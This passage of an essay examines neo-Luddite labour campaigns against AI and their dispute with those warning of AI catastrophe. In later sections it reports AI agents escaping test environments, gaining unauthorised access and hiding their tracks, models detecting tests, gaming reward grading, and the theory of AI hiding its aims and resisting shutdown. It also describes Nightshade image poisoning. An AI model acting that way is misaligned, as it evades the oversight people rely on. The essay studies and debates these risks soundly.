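Journalists at the news site Politico have tested how well such a contract works. Their union, the PEN Guild, ratified its first contract in 2024. It required the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that would materially affect people's duties or could lead to layoffs. It also required any AI used in newsgathering to meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

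The PEN Guild filed grievances against Politico in August 2024 over two AI tools. One published live summaries of that year's Democratic convention and vice-presidential debate on Politico's homepage, without human editing. The other, Capitol AI Report-Builder, wrote 500-word policy reports for paying subscribers. The reports cited journalists' work, but no editor reviewed them. One live summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's style guide bars, according to NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations*.

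An arbitrator rather than a government labour board decided the case, so the question was whether Politico had broken its contract. He ruled on 26 November 2025 that it had. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), he found that the company had given no proper notice or chance to bargain over either tool, and that both had published errors. Merchant hailed the ruling in his newsletter article *Journalists win a key battle over AI in the newsroom*.

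After the ruling, the union and the company spent months negotiating what would happen to the tools, which the ruling had not settled. NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* (2026) reports that Politico agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to bring back the live summaries. This is the clearest case in which workers used a contract to get a generative AI product withdrawn, but more than a year passed between the grievances and the ruling.

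Part of the case depended on the quality of the tools. The arbitrator wrote that AI, as Politico had used it, "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". That reasoning will weaken as AI gets more accurate, but an employer would still have to give the union 60 days' notice and bargain, even over a tool that made no mistakes. It is less certain what the union could get from those talks, because the employer would not have to agree to its demands.

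Few journalists have such a contract. Columbia Journalism Review's *In a Volatile Landscape for AI and Labor Rights* cites a 2022 Pew survey in which about one in six journalists at US news outlets belonged to a union and another 41 percent said they would join one if they could. The magazine also reported that an executive at the newspaper chain McClatchy said the company would put reporters' bylines on AI-generated content wherever a union contract did not forbid it.

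### Artists' letters and lawsuits

Illustrators have mostly had to rely on persuasion and the courts. In 2023 the artist Molly Crabapple helped organise an open letter urging publishers to restrict their use of AI-generated illustrations. She is openly part of the neo-Luddite revival. Nichols (2026), in *As AI Breathes Down Our Necks, It’s Time for a Luddite Renaissance*, quotes her as saying that bosses "concocted" the image of the Luddite as a stupid worker who smashes machines.

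A letter like this works, if at all, by making a publisher fear embarrassment. That may protect magazine illustrations and book covers, which readers see and artists talk about. But many illustrators earn their living from less visible work, such as pictures for a company's internal presentations. Nobody outside the company sees those pictures, so nobody complains when AI makes them. Merchant told Bateman that illustrators and copywriters report their biggest losses in this less visible work.

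Lawsuits have brought in more money. Three authors sued the AI company Anthropic in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup held that training a model on books was fair use, an exception in US copyright law that requires neither permission nor payment. But Anthropic had also downloaded millions of pirated books to build a permanent library, which he held was not fair use. The company agreed that September to settle for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books.

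The very large settlement paid for the piracy, not for the training. Under Alsup's ruling a company can buy one copy of a novel, scan it and train a model on it, and the novelist earns a single royalty. The settlement gave nothing to copywriters whose clients now use chatbots. It covered only books with a timely copyright registration, and authors generally had to share the money with their publishers.

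Alsup's view of training may not prevail. Another federal court rejected a fair use defence from Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' legal material to build a rival research tool, although that tool did not generate text. The WGA has backed Thomson Reuters in that case, and in October 2026 it joined other unions in supporting The New York Times against Microsoft and OpenAI. Even if the unions' side wins, copyright will give a say to whoever owns the work. Studios own most of the scripts they commission, so writers also need a contract clause on licensing.

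### Why freelancers gain least

Bateman, summing up Merchant's interviews, said that freelancers and gig workers are the most vulnerable because they are only marginally attached to an employer. They are also the least able to bargain. US antitrust law generally treats independent contractors as separate businesses, so illustrators who agreed among themselves to refuse work below a certain rate could be sued for price-fixing. Employees who do the same through a union are exempt.

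Screenwriters and actors move from job to job, as illustrators do, but they can bargain collectively because studios hire them as employees. The big studios also bargain together through the AMPTP, so one contract covers most of the trade. An illustrator may have thirty unconnected clients. If she and her friends refuse to correct AI images, a client can find someone else the same afternoon, possibly in another country.

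The knitters of 1811 were also scattered, but the machines undercutting them at least stood in nearby villages.

### Luddite clubs

The best-known young people to take up the Luddite name were teenagers rather than workers in dispute with an employer. Logan Lane, a Brooklyn high-school student, gave up her smartphone during the pandemic and started the Luddite Club with a few others. They used flip phones, or no phone at all, and met on Sundays in Prospect Park to read, draw and talk. A New York Times profile in December 2022 made the club famous. Members started groups at other schools and took the idea to college, as Lane did when she went to Oberlin in Ohio.

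By 2026 such clubs were spreading across American campuses, according to NPR's *Get with the times*, which attributes their growth largely to worries about social media and mental health. That June, anonymous activists in New York began "The Summer of Ludd", a series of events without social media. Northeastern University's *What would Ned Ludd have to say about artificial intellgience?* (2026) notes that The Wall Street Journal declared a "Hot Luddite Summer".

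Merchant welcomes these groups. He told NPR that many of the new Luddites are rejecting "Big Tech's colonization over their lives". Like the labour critics, the clubs believe that people may refuse a technology even if everyone else has adopted it, and they often distrust the same companies. The clubs and the labour critics may also be drawing closer. At graduation ceremonies in 2026, students booed speakers who praised AI. These students were about to enter the junior office jobs where hiring has fallen most, according to the payroll data.

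Their methods have less in common. A teenager who gives up Instagram solves much of her own problem that day, even if nobody joins her, but a copywriter who gives up ChatGPT does not solve hers, because her client can still use it. Delivery drivers cannot even give up their phones, since they get their orders through them. The clubs' refusal is a personal choice for people who can do without the technology, whereas neo-Luddites judge a technology by who controls it at work, which a worker can rarely change by herself.

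The clubs could still support the labour critique by helping people learn to organise or by building sympathy for strikers, but there is little evidence yet that they have done either.

### Machine-breaking today

Writers who admire the Luddites seldom urge people to break machines. Nichols thinks the decision to destroy machines has "scant relevance" today and that the refusal to accept progress on the owners' terms is the part worth copying. Merchant defends the original frame-breakers, but he asked Bateman which tasks people want machines to do at all, a matter for politics and bargaining. Mueller is more sympathetic to sabotage, which he treats as one way workers have slowed machinery down.

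Campaigners have a practical reason for restraint as well as a moral one. When knitters broke a wide frame, its owner lost its output until he repaired or replaced it. A chatbot runs on computers in many places, so its owner can move the work if some fail. Campaigners against data centres mostly try to stop construction through planning boards and legislation.

People have also attacked driverless taxis, which are automated but are not generative AI. A crowd burned an empty Waymo taxi in San Francisco's Chinatown in February 2024, and several more burned in Los Angeles in June 2025 during protests against immigration raids. Neither attack has a known connection to Merchant's school or to the Luddite clubs.

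Nightshade, a program that computer scientists at the University of Chicago released in January 2024, is the nearest thing to frame-breaking in the artists' dispute. It makes small changes to an image that people hardly notice. A model trained on enough of these images learns the wrong associations, and may draw a cat when someone asks for a dog. An artist who uses Nightshade alters only her own pictures, so she damages a model only if its developer takes them for training.

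Nightshade's creators said they wanted to make training on unlicensed images costly enough that companies would prefer to pay for a licence. This is close to what Hobsbawm meant by collective bargaining by riot, and freelancers can do it without a union. But the tactic works only while AI developers cannot detect the altered images, and in 2025 other researchers presented LightShed, a program that detects and removes Nightshade's changes.

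## The dispute with people who warn of AI catastrophe

Neo-Luddites and people who worry about catastrophic risk both want to slow the AI companies down. Catastrophic risk is the possibility that advanced AI kills very many people, takes control from humanity, or even causes human extinction. But Merchant has long suspected that warnings about this risk help the companies, and he calls them "doom marketing" when they advertise the power of the product.

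### Merchant's case

In a 2023 Los Angeles Times column headlined "Afraid of AI? The startups selling it want you to be", Merchant argued that AI executives have commercial reasons to keep telling the public they fear their own products. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had recently said he was "a little bit scared" of the technology his company sells. In Merchant's view, such statements help sales because people are curious to try something that might change the world, and because companies buy automation when they fear that competitors will get it first. For the second reason he drew on the historian David Noble, who traced much of the factory automation of the 1970s and 1980s to this fear among managers.

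Merchant also argued that if OpenAI truly feared its product, it would not put it into a search engine that billions of people can use. Altman defended early release as a way for OpenAI to make its mistakes while the stakes were fairly low. Merchant replied that the public would then have to trust a company with revenue targets. He worried that talk of all-powerful AI obscured more immediate problems, such as biased results and the falling value of copywriters' and artists' work.

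The argument returned in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the company and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what their developers intend, known as alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent.

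Merchant answered four days after the resignation, in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* (2026). He told readers not to worry that AI would kill everyone, but he also wrote that AI systems had hacked other companies, generated kill lists for the government and gone on sale as replacements for workers. They did so, he argued, "because people have programmed, calibrated, and directed them to". He therefore sees the companies as the danger, and he thinks the public can stop them.

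### Four claims that run together

Someone who dismisses warnings of AI catastrophe as marketing may mean that the people giving them are insincere, that the warnings help sell AI, that they distract from present harms, or that they are false. These claims need different evidence, and the warnings could be true even if the first three claims are correct.

Few of the better-informed critics now claim that the warnings are insincere. Merchant told Hendrix in *Is OpenAI Cultivating Fear to Sell AI?* (2023) that he did not know how far OpenAI's strategy was conscious, and that he suspected recklessness more than malice. The British socialist writer Richard Seymour is harsher about the warnings, but in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) he accepts that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, thinks extinction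 by 2030 is a fantasy, but in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) he treats Coxon as a credible witness to what people at the two companies think.

Coxon says the fear is "not a marketing stunt". He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, so he gains nothing by raising its value. He still holds shares in OpenAI, however. He also claims that many executives tone down their fears for the press and sound more afraid in private. If he is right, the companies are understating their fears in public, which makes it less likely that they are using fear as marketing.

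In *AI may “kill all humans,” industry leaders say* (2026), Merchant asks why anyone who believed this would keep building. In *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), the technology blogger paddo reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and then published a plan to keep building. According to Seymour, insiders usually answer that less careful people would otherwise build it first. The answer is convenient for people whose salaries depend on it, but they can still believe it. Merchant's question is more damaging as a criticism of who gets to decide whether to build AI. If a company thinks its product might kill everyone, the public has good reason to take that decision away from it, even if the company's estimate of the risk is far too high. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* makes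 this argument and asks why private companies hold such power, whether or not extinction is likely.

The claim that these warnings serve as a sales pitch has more support. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned, and Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, repeats the point that a warning can advertise a technology's extraordinary power. But warnings can also do the companies a lot of harm. Within days of Coxon's posts, Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to ban the superintelligent AI that, according to Coxon, both companies were racing to build.

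The warnings could be right even if the only motive for them were profit. An arms maker gains from its bomb's fearsome reputation, but the bomb is still dangerous. It is sensible to check a seller's claim with people who are not selling anything. *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), Leigh Phillips's left-wing reply to the critics, does this by citing the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned about risks to banking systems, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. Their independence gives their views some weight, although a threat to banks is far less serious than human extinction.

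### Could the warnings be true?

Some critics argue from technology leaders' failed predictions. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, lists examples from the end of spam to life in the metaverse. Phillips answers that the wolf does come in the fable. Failed predictions are a reason to distrust the people who made them, but they are weak evidence about AI systems that did not exist at the time.

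Seymour has a better argument because it concerns the machines. The theory he attacks, which he traces to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is roughly that a system can be very capable without sharing its designers' aims, and that training may leave it with a goal nobody intended. Almost any goal would give it a reason to avoid being switched off, gather resources and hide what it is doing until nobody can stop it. Seymour objects that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat. He says researchers call a regular pattern in its output a "goal" and then slip into treating the pattern as a cause that could generate further goals.

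He may be right about what a model lacks inside, but if an agent regularly gets around restrictions to finish a task, it makes little difference to the people it harms whether it really wanted anything. It is still unclear how far such behaviour could go, and arguing about the word "goal" doesn't settle that.

The best recent evidence for the warnings comes from AI companies' own disclosures. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. According to Phillips, OpenAI's agents had explicit instructions not to go online and tried to cover their tracks. Coxon adds that models now notice when someone is testing them, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring. None of this comes close to killing everyone, but it counts against the idea that AI systems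 do only what people tell them to.

Merchant would answer that people chose to build these agents, gave them tools and ran them behind weak barriers, and he does write that the companies "allowed" their systems to carry out hacks. This is a good argument about blame, since a mill owner is responsible when his boiler explodes even if he did not intend it. But blaming him does not make the boiler safe, and "directed" is the wrong word for something the engineers had forbidden. Merchant could make the narrower claim that people decide whether to build and release such systems. This is true for now, but the people who warn of catastrophe doubt that it will stay true.

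Two of the most prominent people who warn of AI catastrophe did so at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Forbes Australia reported. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, said that superintelligence is closer than people expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. Hinton had left Google in 2023 to speak more freely.

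Merchant might point out that Christiano's problem also begins with people, because companies choose what to reward. Christiano could agree, and add that the trouble is that a model may learn something from the reward that nobody chose. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball complains that journalists assume the people who make the technology must know best. His complaint is a fair warning about estimates of the risk of an AI takeover. Christiano and Hinton know a great deal about how training goes wrong, but there are no past takeovers from which to calculate a risk, so a figure such as 10 percent is an expert's guess.

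### Do the warnings distract from present harms?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about harms that AI does now. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants, who lived in the US and the UK according to DIZH, a research programme of Zurich's universities. Hoes and Gilardi recorded their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. Each participant saw one kind of news headline, which presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits.

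Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about extinction. Headlines about catastrophe made them worry more about it, but no less about present harms. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, in which people have a fixed amount of concern, so worrying about extinction leaves less for other harms.

Merchant and like-minded critics can still defend a version of their argument that the experiments did not test. Although voters can worry about two things at once, a legislative committee may have time for only one AI bill, and a foundation that funds research on AI takeovers cannot spend the same money on a union's legal costs. The experiments also had people read a few headlines, which is different from living through years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, also treats the effects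 on political agendas, funding and regulation as open questions.

It would be difficult to show that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. For the claim to hold, according to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), such talk must have increased hype and investment, and the increase must then have drawn attention from those harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation for the link between the talk and the investment, which is that ChatGPT set off the investment, and the investment then made more people worry about extinction. It accepts that technology executives could distract from current harms when they resist regulation and propose to regulate themselves, but argues that critics should then blame the lobbying, which executives could do without mentioning extinction.

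### When employers no longer need workers

The groups disagree more deeply about the remedy. Neo-Luddites put their hopes in organised workers, whose strikes work because the employer loses what they would have produced. Suppose a firm earns $100,000 a day from its employees' work. A strike would cost the firm $40,000 a day if software took over 60 percent of that work and could run unattended, and nothing if software took over all of it.

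The decline may not be steady. If the software does 60 percent of the work but a person must approve everything before it goes out, a strike still costs the full $100,000, and the remaining workers may have more leverage than before. But they lose that leverage once the firm no longer needs their approval.

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues extended this reasoning to the whole of society in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. They argue that this dependence does much to keep institutions working for people, alongside formal rights such as the vote, and that institutions will have less reason to care what people want as AI takes over the work. People's losses of influence also reinforce one another, because those who gain economically can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion.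 People might eventually lose the ability to change course permanently, even if no machine ever rebelled.

Merchant's reply to Coxon does not answer this argument. Companies could direct their AI at every step, as he says, and most people could still end up powerless. The theory resembles his own account of the factory owners, but its outcome is worse. It also directly threatens his remedy. The Hollywood writers won their terms in 2023 because studios could not do without them, and they will have to renew their contract in 2030 with whatever leverage they still have then.

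The labour movement's answer is to organise now. Workers who still have leverage can use it to win laws, or part-ownership of the machines, that might protect them after they lose that leverage. In *The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted*, an interview with Hayes, Merchant urges union organisers to treat AI as a catalyst, and says some union leaders are still too timid because they don't want to look like Luddites. His advice holds even if full automation never arrives, because workers will still have gained from organising.

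But laws protect workers only while governments uphold them, and the woollen workers lost their legal protections in 1809, when the mills still needed plenty of skilled labour. Time may also be short. Even with a union contract, the Politico journalists waited more than a year for their ruling. That pace might be adequate if automation takes decades, but it would be far too slow on Christiano's timetable. Campaigners would then need governments to slow AI development first, to give unions time to act.

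### Alliances

Merchant does not expect AI to exterminate humanity, but he thinks the fear that it will "may help fuel the movement against it". He suggests that Coxon's warning spread widely because people already knew about the companies' conduct, the harm to jobs and the physical impact of data centres.

Warnings of extinction may not be an effective way to mobilize people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, argues that such warnings have failed to produce a lasting movement and that nearer harms such as job loss raise concern more effectively. A San Francisco protest against the AI race in March 2026 drew a couple of hundred people at most, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Coxon's posts reached a far larger audience six months later, though reading a post takes less commitment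 than joining a march.

Garrison Lovely, the journalist who wrote about automation and bargaining power, tries to unite the two concerns. Lovely wrote about extinction risk in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* and has since published a book, *Obsolete*, about the AI industry's race to replace people. Jacobin's review of the book, *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?*, describes it as treating human obsolescence as a problem of political economy. On this view, a worker who fears for her job and a researcher who fears an AI takeover both object to a very small group of people deciding for everyone else.

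Sanders has turned much the same idea into a programme. He and Democratic staff on a Senate committee issued a report warning that AI could eliminate 100 million American jobs, and in December 2025 he called for a moratorium on new data centres to "give democracy a chance to catch up", as Nichols recounts. In February 2026 he met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligent AI. In September he and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill that would ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced AI research until the US has strict safety rules. Sanders rejects the Luddite label, but his moratorium would give the public a say before owners install the machines, which is what Merchant says the Luddites wanted.

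The coalition also includes people on the right. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reports that at an event in Washington that September, Sanders and Steve Bannon, the right-wing broadcaster, both warned of catastrophic risks and of the companies' power. Sanders wanted Congress to act, while Bannon preferred an order from President Trump.

The groups can most easily work together in opposing data centres. Merchant told Hayes that at one point about 30 percent of the projects that met sustained opposition were cancelled. In Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, entertainment and health-care workers joined homeowners and students to stop a data centre, and the city then banned data centres. Stopping a project spares neighbours the noise and the demand for water and power. It also helps safety campaigners by slowing the growth of the computing power that companies use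 to train larger models. Workers gain less directly, because an employer can use AI that runs in another state.

Some people on each side want no alliance. Seymour sees the extinction story as a fantasy that distracts from the damage AI already does and makes the insiders' work look important enough to deserve unprecedented investment. He has a point, since a campaigner who tells Congress that AI will soon surpass everyone is also telling employers that it can replace their staff. On the other side, the policy commentator Anton Leicht told Transformer that a popular movement might try to address everybody's complaints and end up dropping the issue of extinction. The two sides could still cooperate on a particular bill or building site, where they need to agree only on what they want to stop.

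An alliance between neo-Luddites and people who warn of AI catastrophe would be harder to keep together if researchers learned to control AI reliably. Campaigners who fear only a takeover would have little reason to oppose AI, but it would be a more dependable replacement for workers such as translators.
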